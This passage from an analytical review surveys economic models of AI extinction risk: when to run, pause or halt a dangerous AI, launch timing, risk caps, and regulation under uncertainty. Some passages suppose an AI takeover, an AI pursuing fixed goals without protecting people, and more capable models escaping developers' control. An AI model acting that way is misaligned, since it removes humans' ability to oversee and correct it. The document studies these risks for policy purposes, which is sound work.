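The total risk over all future time is 4.4 percent, the same as for the 4.5-year run at full speed, but people eventually become much richer. Expected welfare is 320, compared with 304 for the best run at a fixed 10 percent and 300 for refusing the AI. An AI whose speed the planner can adjust is worth as much as a safe, permanent rise in consumption of about 66 percent, compared with about 9 percent for one that the planner can only run at full speed or switch off.

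Jones's 2010 model seems to be an exception, because growth fades gradually even though the hazard is proportional to growth. The fading occurs because Jones measures growth as a percentage of what each generation starts with, which makes one large leap slightly more dangerous than the same rise in small steps. A 57 percent rise adds 0.057 to the cumulative hazard if it happens in a single generation, but only 0.045 if it happens in many small steps. That difference is enough to make each generation hold back.

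None of these papers measures how AI risk varies with speed. A company that releases models faster may have less time to test each one, and mistakes in one system might make mistakes in another harder to notice. Both would make the hazard rise steeply with speed. But if someone could steal an AI and misuse it at any time, much of the danger would depend on how much time passes, and slowing progress wouldn't remove it.

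### How faster growth could lower the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress will often reduce the total chance of extinction. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels, and faster progress reduces the time spent at each level. If more advanced technology never becomes safe enough, extinction is certain whether or not society speeds up for a while. If it does become safe enough, faster progress gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner.

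Stopping all progress is the worst choice in this model because it leaves a constant hazard in place forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining the world returned to its 1924 condition. The yearly hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again, and a world that kept repeating the century would presumably destroy itself eventually.

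Trammell and Aschenbrenner then give a reason to expect safer technology. In their model, society can consume everything its technology allows or give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. When society is poor, it gives up nothing, and the hazard rises as technology advances. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it spends a growing share of its resources on safety and the hazard falls. They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use to describe pollution that rises and then falls as a country develops.

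Humanity has a chance of surviving forever on this path only if γ is above 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the hazard eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, too slowly for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. With γ below 1, the hazard levels off above zero.

In their numerical example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65 percent. Faster progress improves survival in this model, but jumping ahead by a decade's progress today would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

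### Would a risky AI get humanity to safety sooner?

These results don't automatically justify running a dangerous AI. Suppose ordinary growth is 2 percent a year with an annual hazard of 0.1 percent, and the AI raises growth to 10 percent. Society then passes through each level of technology five times as fast, so the AI lowers the total risk only if the annual hazard while it runs is less than five times the ordinary one, or 0.5 percent. Jones's hazards of 1 and 2 percent exceed this limit. At 1 percent, the 4.5-year run adds about 0.045 to the cumulative hazard, whereas ordinary growth would take 23 years to reach the same consumption and add about 0.023.

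The argument for speed also assumes that all technologies advance together. If AI advanced quickly while vaccines and safety rules improved at their usual pace, the danger could grow faster than the protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up only the dangerous technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that steering research towards protective technology for several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon. This wouldn't require slowing science as a whole.

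Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, the risk created by advancing technology, and place Jones's AI model in this category. With this kind of risk, the speed of progress doesn't affect the total risk of reaching a given level of technology, and never advancing is the safest path. But if developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one at a time, faster progress raises the total risk unless society responds with more safety measures. In their model, this response can make faster progress lower the total risk, even when the hazard rises quite steeply with speed. They caution that the model exaggerates this effect because it assumes that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

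State risk and transition risk together can make a moderate speed the safest. Suppose the yearly hazard is 0.1 percent from time alone plus 0.9 times the square of the growth rate, for a total of 1 percent at 10 percent growth. The total risk of reaching any given consumption level is then lowest at 3.3 percent growth, where the two parts are equal. Reaching 1.57 times today's consumption carries a risk of 2.7 percent at that rate, compared with 4.4 percent at 10 percent growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise conclude in the newer version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth reduces total risk as well as raising consumption.

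Critics have questioned whether rising wealth would bring safety. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports that the philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier draft, arguing that the worst risks come from new technology rather than higher consumption. The later model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that countries may keep building dangerous weapons however rich they become, because they fear being conquered. The change doesn't solve that problem, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that severe and lasting policy failures could overturn their result.

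The online thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises another objection, that speeding up may be a mistake if the hazard is low now and the peak ahead is high. This is right over a limited period. In the numerical example above, humanity faces a 35 percent risk of extinction over its whole future. If the hazard instead stayed at today's 0.1 percent a year, the total risk would take about 430 years to reach 35 percent. The case for speeding through the peak therefore depends on caring about what happens several centuries from now.

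### When the hazard rises with consumption

Growiec and Prettner consider a world in which growth itself becomes more dangerous. After an AI takeover, the economy grows very quickly, which increases side effects such as pollution, deadlier weapons or the psychological strain of living in a world people no longer control. A well-designed AI would notice the danger and respond. But an AI whose goals became fixed before anyone understood the danger might keep pursuing growth without protecting people. The hazard would then rise with consumption, and extinction would eventually be certain.

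In one version, the hazard rises towards a ceiling. The table shows the highest ceiling at which the planner would still choose the AI over ordinary growth, assuming a discount rate of 3 percent.

| Curvature γ | Highest ceiling at 5% growth | Highest ceiling at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2% a year | 8.9% a year |
| 1 | 0.32% a year | 1.7% a year |
| 1.5 | 0.004% a year | 0.009% a year |

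As in the other results, the planner tolerates almost no risk when curvature (γ) is above 1. In a second version of the model, where the hazard has no ceiling and rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner refuses the AI at γ = 1.5 or 2 unless consumption has practically no effect on the hazard.

The figures for γ above 1 are so low partly because of how Growiec and Prettner scale utility. They set it to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results for a one-time risk imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption with logarithmic utility, 430 with γ = 1.5 and 47,000 with γ = 2. Jones uses 6 years in every case. With Jones's value, the results for γ above and below 1 would still differ, but the planner with γ = 1.5 would tolerate considerably more risk than the table shows.

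Their planner also has to accept the AI forever or refuse it, because they treat a takeover as irreversible. If people could still halt the AI, a hazard that rose with consumption would be a reason to halt it earlier. Suppose the hazard in Jones's basic model starts at 1 percent a year and grows in proportion to consumption. The same stopping rule applies with the current hazard, so the planner halts when v(c) = g/δ(c). At 10 percent growth and with logarithmic utility, the best time to run the AI falls from 40 years to 4.4, and the total risk falls from 33 percent to 5.4 percent. With γ = 2, the best time falls from 4.5 years to 2.4. Planners with these two utility functions now almost agree on when to halt, because continuing for 40 years would raise the hazard to about 55 percent a year, which even the planner with logarithmic utility would refuse.

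## Waiting for the hazard to fall

If researchers can make an AI safer while it is switched off, society might do better to leave it off for some years and start with a lower hazard. Waiting postpones the gains. It also lengthens the run that follows, because the planner stops when v(c*) = g/δ, and a lower hazard δ raises that ratio.

Safety progress can also make a halt temporary. If the hazard falls at all after the planner has stopped the AI, g/δ rises above v(c) and the AI is worth restarting.

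### When another month of waiting pays

Suppose that consumption stays flat while the AI is off and that a paused AI is harmless. Let W₀ be the expected welfare from refusing the AI for good, and W(δ) the expected welfare from starting the best run at hazard δ. Until the pause ends, people live exactly as they would have without the AI, so the welfare from a pause of s years followed by the best run is

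W₀ + exp(−ρs) × [W(δ(s)) − W₀].

If the hazard falls at a rate λ during the pause, the planner should keep waiting as long as

λ × δ × M > ρ × (W − W₀),

where M is the welfare gained per unit of reduction in the hazard. The left side is the value of a year's fall in the hazard, and the right side is the cost of a year's delay. Dividing both by 12 gives the comparison for a month.

A planner with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent faces 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard. Refusing the AI is worth 300 and running it immediately is worth 304. If the hazard falls at 10 percent a year, waiting a month gains about 0.11 and loses about 0.007. The loss is small because running the AI immediately is worth only 4 more than refusing it, and a year's delay loses 2 percent of that gain. Waiting is worthwhile whenever the hazard falls faster than about 0.6 percent a year.

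The table shows the best pause for different rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in the hazard during the pause | Best pause, γ = 1 | Best pause, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 26 years | 25 years |
| 2% | 36 years | 37 years |
| 5% | 30 years | 32 years |
| 10% | 21 years | 24 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 8 years |

The two planners wait for almost the same length of time but run the AI for very different periods. At 10 percent progress, the planner with γ = 2 starts when the hazard has fallen to 0.09 percent a year, then runs the AI for 27 years at a total risk of 2.5 percent. If this planner had started immediately, the run would have been shorter and the total risk higher, at 4.4 percent. With the option to wait, the AI is worth as much as a safe, permanent rise in consumption of about 71 percent, compared with 9 percent for an immediate start. The planner with logarithmic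 utility starts when the hazard is 0.12 percent a year and runs the AI for almost 800 years, at a total risk of about 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for an immediate start.

These pauses are long because the calculation assumes that safety research keeps up the same pace for decades and that nothing else goes wrong meanwhile. Allowing for ordinary growth doesn't justify starting early, though. If consumption grows at 2 percent a year without the AI, the planner with γ = 2 would never start at a 1 percent hazard, but would start after roughly 30 years if the hazard fell by 10 percent a year.

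### Houlden's two exercises

Houlden studied pausing a much more productive AI, which raises growth to 30 percent a year. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year during the pause and after the halt. In his first exercise, the pause lasts six months and cuts the hazard from 1 percent a year to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent.

The run after the pause was always longer, but in most cases the pause reduced welfare. It helped only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was also low or the pause achieved the larger cut in the hazard. At best, the pause raised the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent, while losses were around 0.4 percent. Delay does more harm when growth is faster, because people are waiting for a larger gain.

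For planners with more curved utility functions, the balance is closer than this suggests. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, the delay from a six-month pause lowers expected welfare by about 0.05 percent, while the smaller cut in the hazard raises it by about 0.12 percent, so the pause produces a small net gain. A higher discount rate shrinks this gain and can turn it into a loss.

In the second exercise, the planner chooses how long to pause, and the hazard falls at a rate of 10 or 20 percent a year during the pause. At 10 percent, a 5-year pause lowers the hazard from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. Houlden reported that the planner paused only if the hazard fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low.

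In August 2025, he added a correction. The code behind the table of optimal pauses had found local optima instead of global ones, so it could miss much better choices. He left the original table in place and linked to new code, which he says shows that pauses are optimal in more cases. The arithmetic for the 5- and 13-year pauses is sound, but the table doesn't reliably show whether those lengths are best or who should not pause.

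The marginal condition supports the correction. With 30 percent growth, γ = 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a hazard that decays at 10 percent a year, the best pause is about 14 years. Pausing that long cuts the total risk of running the AI afterward from 2.4 percent to about 1.5 percent and nearly doubles the gain compared with never using the AI.

### Waiting before a single launch

The calculation changes if the danger comes all at once, when society launches the AI. Waiting then lowers the risk of the launch but exposes people to the background hazard, which is whatever else might kill them first. In Binder's 2021 model, as Bostrom summarises it, society should launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

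"Safety" here means the chance that the launch succeeds. If that chance is A(t) and the background hazard is m, humanity reaches a successful launch with probability exp(−mt) × A(t), which is highest when A′/A = m. Cutting the launch risk from 50 to 45 percent raises the chance of success by a tenth, from 50 to 55 percent, but the same proportional cut from 5 to 4.5 percent raises it by only half a percent. Research that reduces launch risk by a steady proportion each year therefore improves the chance of success less and less, until the gain from another year no longer exceeds the background danger of waiting.

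If the launch risk falls at a rate λ and the background extinction hazard is m, then under the rule a society launches once the launch risk reaches m/(m + λ). With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, this threshold is 0.9 percent. A society that began with a 20 percent launch risk would wait 29 years to reach it.

Bostrom gets much shorter waits because he counts a different cost. He considers only people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average, so his yearly hazard of waiting is 2.5 percent. A successful launch would cut their mortality to that of healthy 20-year-olds. If m₀ is mortality before the launch and m₁ mortality after it, his formula says to launch when the risk falls to

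(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ).

For a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, this gives 19 percent. The same society would wait 29 years to protect humanity from extinction but only eight months to maximise its members' remaining life expectancy. Most of the difference in timing between these models comes from whose deaths are counted as a harm of waiting.

The table combines launch risks from the formula with the waiting times that Bostrom calculated for three initial levels of risk.

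| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, people would die of ordinary causes faster than research could reduce the danger, so they may as well accept a high risk now. When progress is very fast, they wait for a low risk but reach it soon. Waits are longest when progress is between these extremes. Jones's model showed the same pattern, with the longest pauses when the hazard fell by a few percent a year.

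The short waits recommended when safety progress is slow are also the most sensitive to other assumptions. Starting from a 50 percent risk with 1 percent progress a year, Bostrom recommends an immediate launch. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, he recommends waiting 29 years, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, he again recommends launching immediately. Then adding diminishing returns to extra years of life changes the wait to 4.4 years. With 50 percent progress a year, the same four sets of assumptions give waits between 3.2 and 3.9 years. Nobody has a confident estimate of how fast safety research works, though one would settle much of the question of how long to wait.

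A short wait can also leave a very large risk. With all three adjustments, if the chance of the AI killing everyone starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, society launches it after 8.4 years, when the chance is still 20.6 percent.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research might not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom argues that researchers will learn most once they have the finished system, because they can then probe it under controlled conditions and use its own abilities to speed up their work. He assumes that the launch risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system becomes available, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on.

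If the system were available today with a launch risk of 20 percent, the best pause would be 1.3 years, which would cut the risk to about 10.5 percent. The best pause would be 3.6 months if the launch risk were 5 percent, and 6.3 years if it were 80 percent.

These figures are less informative than they look. The fast phases end after 0.3 years (3.6 months), 1.3 years and 6.3 years, so each recommended pause lasts until the assumed progress slows down. Bostrom gives a plausible reason to expect a burst of progress, but doesn't measure its size or length. If the burst lasted three years instead of one, the pause would probably be longer too.

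The burst is also a reason to build the system quickly before pausing. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away by default, the risk starts at 20 percent, and safety research until then would cut that risk by only 5 percent a year. The best policy is then to build the system immediately, if possible, and pause for 1.3 years before full deployment.

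He also lists ways a real pause could do harm. A pause too early may persuade people that pausing is pointless, so that they refuse to do it again when it would help. Development may continue in secret or in less cautious countries. A temporary ban may become permanent. And if chips and algorithms keep improving while development stops, AI could leap forward dangerously when it resumes. For these reasons, he doesn't claim that his results support any particular policy.

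### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Regulators could set limits even if they can't choose the best dates. Gan studies a government that promises both that the chance of catastrophe will never exceed a set level in any month and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late. The one-year limit represents the country's lead over a foreign rival, which could overtake it if the delay were longer.

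In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which takes 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Safety research builds up knowledge S, which multiplies every later hazard by exp(−S), so what researchers learn from current models also reduces the risk from later ones.

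At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over the 18 months is 75 percent, with three quarters of the danger in the last three months. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual pace, lowers the chance to 40 percent. The 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A year of safety research cuts that to 0.493, and existing models add 0.018 during the pause, for a total of 0.511, or a 40 percent risk.

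That result is an assumption of the model, not a finding. The AI Futures Project judged that government risk caps, enforced by outside assessors, would reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan represented that system as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the risk would fall to 40 percent. At that productivity, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

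He uses this productivity to check whether the government can keep its promises. The ceiling in his example is a hazard of about 4.9 percent a month across three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard from operation alone would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the full reduction would take at least 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, the government could not keep both promises under any policy.

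A policy that does keep them starts with a year of only safety research. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

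This leaves customers without service for 30 months, and they lose 13 percent of the total value of services over five years. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, a company could keep both promises with a 7.5-month learning phase, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services. Gan reports services and risk separately, so the model doesn't show whether the lower risk justifies the lost services. Jones's planner would compare the two by measuring both in terms of welfare.

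The policy also relies on the growth in computing power that worries Bostrom. Extra chips make the delayed schedule safer only if the company uses them for safety research. A company that resumed development with its usual share of a supply four times as large would advance faster than before the pause.

### Which inputs are judgments

Five of the inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project: the 18-month period, the 75 percent risk at full speed, the 40 percent risk under government caps, the number of companies and the year of available delay. Gan chose other numbers as illustrations, including a six-month doubling time for computing power and the shares that companies devote to each use. He then fitted the speed of development, the scale of the hazard and the productivity of safety research to the judgments. None of these figures is estimated from data.

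Gan notes that forecasters and surveyed AI researchers have estimated risks much lower than 75 percent, and reruns the scenario with 25, 10 and 5 percent. Safety research must be just as productive, relative to his fitted value, in each case. He sets the ceiling so that keeping to it uses up the year of delay, so a lower risk lowers both the hazard and the ceiling.

The 40 percent matters more, because it determines how well safety research works in the model. It is one opinion about an untested policy, and a moderate change to it would make the two promises incompatible. If the same pause lowered the risk only from 75 to 60 percent, refitting the model would make a month of safety research less than half as productive. With the ceiling unchanged, it would then take about 31 months to make the final AI model safe enough, even if all computing power went to safety, and the government has only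 30.

### Whether to pause early or late

Gan also values each month of a pause, using a condition much like the planner's. A month of waiting reduces the cumulative hazard by

m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the existing model. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as development proceeds, because the existing model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. After month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the total risk.

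This seems to contradict the advice to move fast and pause late, but the two recommendations rest on different assumptions about how knowledge accumulates. If researchers learn equally fast throughout, and everything they learn applies to later models, a 12-month pause works best at the beginning. If the company moves the computing power its capability researchers use into safety work during that pause, then returns to the original schedule, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent.

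Gan tested conditions that would favour waiting. Tripling the productivity of safety research over the period doesn't change the best date to start the pause. If half of early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best date moves only to month 2.1, with almost no benefit. If both happen, the best date is month 9.2, and the pause cuts the risk to 27 percent instead of 30. Even under these conditions, choosing the right date matters much less than pausing at all.

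A ceiling on the monthly hazard can rule out late pauses. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling shortly after month 13, so a pause that starts later comes too late to meet it. A 12-month pause at the beginning keeps total risk low, but the hazard still exceeds the ceiling near the end. A government that promised to limit the danger in every month would therefore need the longer and costlier programme of safety research, even if a simple pause removed most of the total risk.

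## When nobody knows how large the hazard is

The planner in the earlier calculations knows how dangerous the AI is. Real planners would have to choose among estimates that differ widely. Jones writes that the range of uncertainty surely includes both 1 and 2 percent a year, which is enough to leave it in doubt whether to run the AI at all. Estimates of other extinction risks are no more certain. For engineered pandemics, Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that subject experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times the one implied by forecasts from generalists with a good record.

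A planner who doesn't know which estimate of the hazard is right can still average the estimates. But the correct average changes while the AI runs, because each year of survival makes the lower estimates more likely.

### Learning from survival

Imagine 1,000 worlds that all start the same AI. In 500 of them it is harmless, and in the other 500 it has a hazard of 2 percent a year. The average hazard on the first day is 1 percent a year. After 40 years, all 500 harmless worlds remain, along with about 225 of the dangerous ones. People alive then have a 31 percent chance of living in a dangerous world, so their average hazard is 0.62 percent a year.

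In general, if hazard δᵢ has probability pᵢ at the start, the chance of surviving T years is

S(T) = Σ pᵢ × exp(−δᵢT),

and the average hazard among the cases still alive is

δ̄(T) = Σ pᵢ × δᵢ × exp(−δᵢT) / S(T).

This average is also the rate at which S(T) falls, so it takes the place of δ when the planner weighs another year of use. The stopping rule becomes

v(c*) = g / δ̄(T).

The table applies it to the example, with 10 percent growth. The planner continues as long as the third column is larger than v, the value of a year of life.

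| Years survived | Average hazard | Growth divided by average hazard | v, γ = 1 | v, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 10.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.95% | 10.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0.90% | 11.1 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| 40 | 0.62% | 16.1 | 10.0 | 381 |
| 100 | 0.24% | 41.9 | 16.0 | 154,000 |

With logarithmic utility, v never rises high enough for the planner to stop, whereas with a known hazard of 1 percent the planner stops after 40 years. With γ = 2, the run lengthens only from 4.5 years to about 5. Surviving five years lowers the chance that the AI is dangerous only from 50 to 47.5 percent, and by then this planner already has most of the wealth worth taking a risk for.

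The logarithmic result is less sensible than it looks in the table. In the basic model, any chance that the AI is perfectly harmless eventually makes an endless run better than refusing, again because utility has no upper limit. If that chance is 1 percent, this takes about 6,000 years of 10 percent growth. If growth and risk instead arrive year by year and the planner discounts at 2 percent, an endless run is best only when the chance of harmlessness is at least a little above one in four.

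The result doesn't require a chance that the AI is perfectly safe. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes the same averaging for lenders and food-storing animals that don't know their risk of loss, and credits it to Sozou. If the hazard follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 percent, so that small hazards are more likely than large ones, the chance of survival is 1/(1 + T/100) and the average hazard is 1 percent divided by (1 + T/100). Growth divided by this hazard is 10 + T/10, while v under logarithmic utility is 6 + T/10. The first always exceeds the second by 4, so the planner never stops, although extinction is certain in the end. With γ = 2, the run again lasts about 5 years.

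A planner learns much less from surviving when every plausible hazard is substantial. If hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year are equally likely at first, it takes 69 years of use without disaster to halve the odds of the higher one relative to the lower. A planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 7.5 years in this case, compared with 6.7 years when the hazard is known to be 1.5 percent. With γ = 2, the run is about 11 months either way. Still, a plan based on the average hazard does slightly better than refusing the AI.

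### Why a clean record proves little

People can only look back on a history they survived. If the hazard of extinction is 2 percent a year, 45 percent of worlds get through 40 years, and people in all of them can truthfully report that nothing has gone wrong. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model of asteroid impacts and similar disasters to show that survivors tend to underestimate such risks. For example, suppose half of all worlds suffer a catastrophe that leaves observers alive one time in ten. Of 100 worlds, 50 escape it and 5 survive it, so only 9 percent of the surviving worlds have a catastrophe in their history. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no surviving world would have one in its history, however common such catastrophes were.

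The mistake is to treat the record as a fair sample and estimate the hazard from it. The planner's rule avoids this because it starts from odds fixed before the run and counts the worlds that did not survive as losses.

Some hazards can be estimated indirectly. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers cosmic disasters that would sterilise whole planets. If these were frequent, surviving observers should mostly live on planets that formed early. From the date Earth formed, the paper infers that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. This method can't be applied to AI, because it needs information about many other planets and we know of no other civilisation that has built AI.

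The more practical objection is that the hazard may change. Gan expects danger to rise with capability, because a more capable model is more likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend and better at escaping control. If so, having survived weak systems is little evidence that strong ones are safe.

Suppose the odds that the AI is harmless are still even, but the hazard from the dangerous version starts at 0.1 percent a year and grows by 10 percent a year along with consumption. After 20 years without an accident, the chance that the AI is dangerous has fallen only from 50 to 48 percent, while the average hazard has risen from 0.05 to 0.36 percent a year. After 40 years without an accident, the average hazard is 2 percent, forty times its starting level, even though survival has made people more confident that the AI is harmless.

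### What a test would be worth

Surviving is a slow way to learn how large the hazard is, because the only sign of a large hazard is the catastrophe itself. A test that measured the hazard beforehand would be far more valuable, especially to a cautious planner.

In the earlier example, the AI is either harmless or has a 2 percent hazard, γ = 2, and the discount rate is 2 percent. Refusing the AI is worth 300, and the best blind run, which lasts about 5 years without the planner knowing which kind of AI it is, is worth 304. If a test could tell the planner which kind it is, the planner would run a harmless AI forever and refuse a dangerous one, which is worth 321 on average. This is equivalent to a safe, permanent 71 percent rise in consumption, compared with about 9.5 percent for the blind run. The planner would be willing to leave the AI off for almost 80 years to get the test result. The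 logarithmic planner, who gains more from starting, would wait about 22 years.

These figures assume that a perfect test exists and that people can carry it out without using the AI. Economists who model learning about new technology disagree mainly about the second assumption.

### When the evidence arrives by itself

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour starting slowly. In their model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't go back, and they suffer damage from then on.

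Let μ be the chance that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λ × μ × (1 − μ). The 1,000 worlds follow the same equation, except that people there learned only while the AI ran, whereas in this model they learn at the same speed whether or not any sector has adopted the technology.

Waiting therefore provides information for nothing but lost output. If R is the quality of the new technology relative to the old, a sector with damage d (as a multiple of its output) should switch when

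R − 1 > μλη × [1/(ρ − g0) + (d − 1) × R/(ρ − g)],

where η is the chance of getting stuck. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is this year's chance of a disaster that the sector can't escape, multiplied by everything it would then lose.

In the numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times output. Ordinary growth is 2 percent and the discount rate is 4 percent. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up when μ is low. It takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

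A better technology can spread more slowly because damage grows along with it. Each unit of lasting damage is also divided by ρ − g, so it weighs seven times as much at 3.8 percent growth as at 2.6 percent. In addition, a short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The condition implies that faster growth brings the first switch forward from year 18 to year 9 but delays adoption in the most dangerous sectors. When damage is smaller than the output the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption.

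These results don't carry over directly to Jones's question. Extinction is one motive for Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but the disaster in it reduces output and leaves people alive. Their planner is also risk-neutral, and the growth rate has to stay below the discount rate, so the model excludes 10 percent growth unless the discount rate is even higher. They assume that learning doesn't depend on use, but they call this a simplification and suggest that society might learn something from early adoption in a few sectors.

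### When the evidence comes from use

Gans (2024) challenges that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He compares "lab learning", which needs no adoption, with learning by doing, where harms show up only once people use the technology. It is hard to find out in a lab, for instance, whether the long-term gains from personal tuition will outweigh the motivation students lose because of AI.

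His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, damage d, which is larger than b. With learning by doing, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted. If people can undo adoption, it pays to adopt fully at once as long as

μ ≤ (1 + β)b / (d + βb),

where β is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its own welfare formula.) Without learning, the limit would be b/d. A planner who expects to lose in the first period may therefore adopt anyway, to find out whether to continue.

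The table shows an example calculated from Gans's expressions for welfare. In it, damage is three times the benefit, the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first, and a laboratory detects a real harm half the time.

| How the planner learns | Can people undo adoption? | First-period adoption if harm is 30% likely | If harm is 36% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | 100% | 0 |
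| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 59% | 44% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0 |
| In the laboratory | No | 0 | 0 |

Gans thus favours starting early to learn, most clearly when people can reverse adoption. If they can't, learning makes an optimist more cautious and a pessimist bolder. The bottom row of the table is a simpler form of the case that Acemoglu and Lensman study, and there the planner waits. Economic Policy's own summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, goes too far when it concludes that learning in the real world removes any reason to delay, since the 59 percent in the table is a delay.

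Limited trials fall between laboratory tests and release across the whole economy. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), Gans recommends small experiments that could find harms while they are still easy to contain. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. Small trials weaken the case for rapid adoption if they reveal the same harms as widespread use would.

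Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which society survives and can respond to in the second period. If the harm is extinction, there is no second period, and using the AI to see whether it kills everyone provides only the survival evidence discussed earlier.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, a firm learns about a technology both from scaling it up and from the passage of time. The firm chooses how far to scale up in each period and can never scale back down. The technology is either good, so that more of it is better, or bad, so that more of it is worse. The firm gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm than society does, and it may know more than the regulator.

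Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guarantee in the worst case, when the alternatives include taxes, permanent caps, and mixtures of policies. To set the limit, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology by each date if it were in charge, given what it has learned by then. It forbids the firm from going further and charges it nothing for staying below the limit.

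Leaving the firm alone below the limit works because the firm is less cautious than the regulator. If the firm holds back, it probably expects bad news that would matter even more to society. If it knows nothing the regulator doesn't, it goes no further than the regulator would have gone. Among policies with this guarantee, the limit is also the only one the regulator would still want to keep at every later stage, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) already had caps that adjust as a regulator learns, but it did not give time a separate role.

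The speed limit follows the path the regulator would choose if it were in charge, which could mean starting slowly, starting early or waiting. The limit stays low at first if waiting reveals more about the dangers than use does, but it has to allow some early use if only use reveals them. Nobody in this model can lower the technology level, so Jones's halt isn't possible either. The regulator can stop further scaling, but existing technology stays in use.

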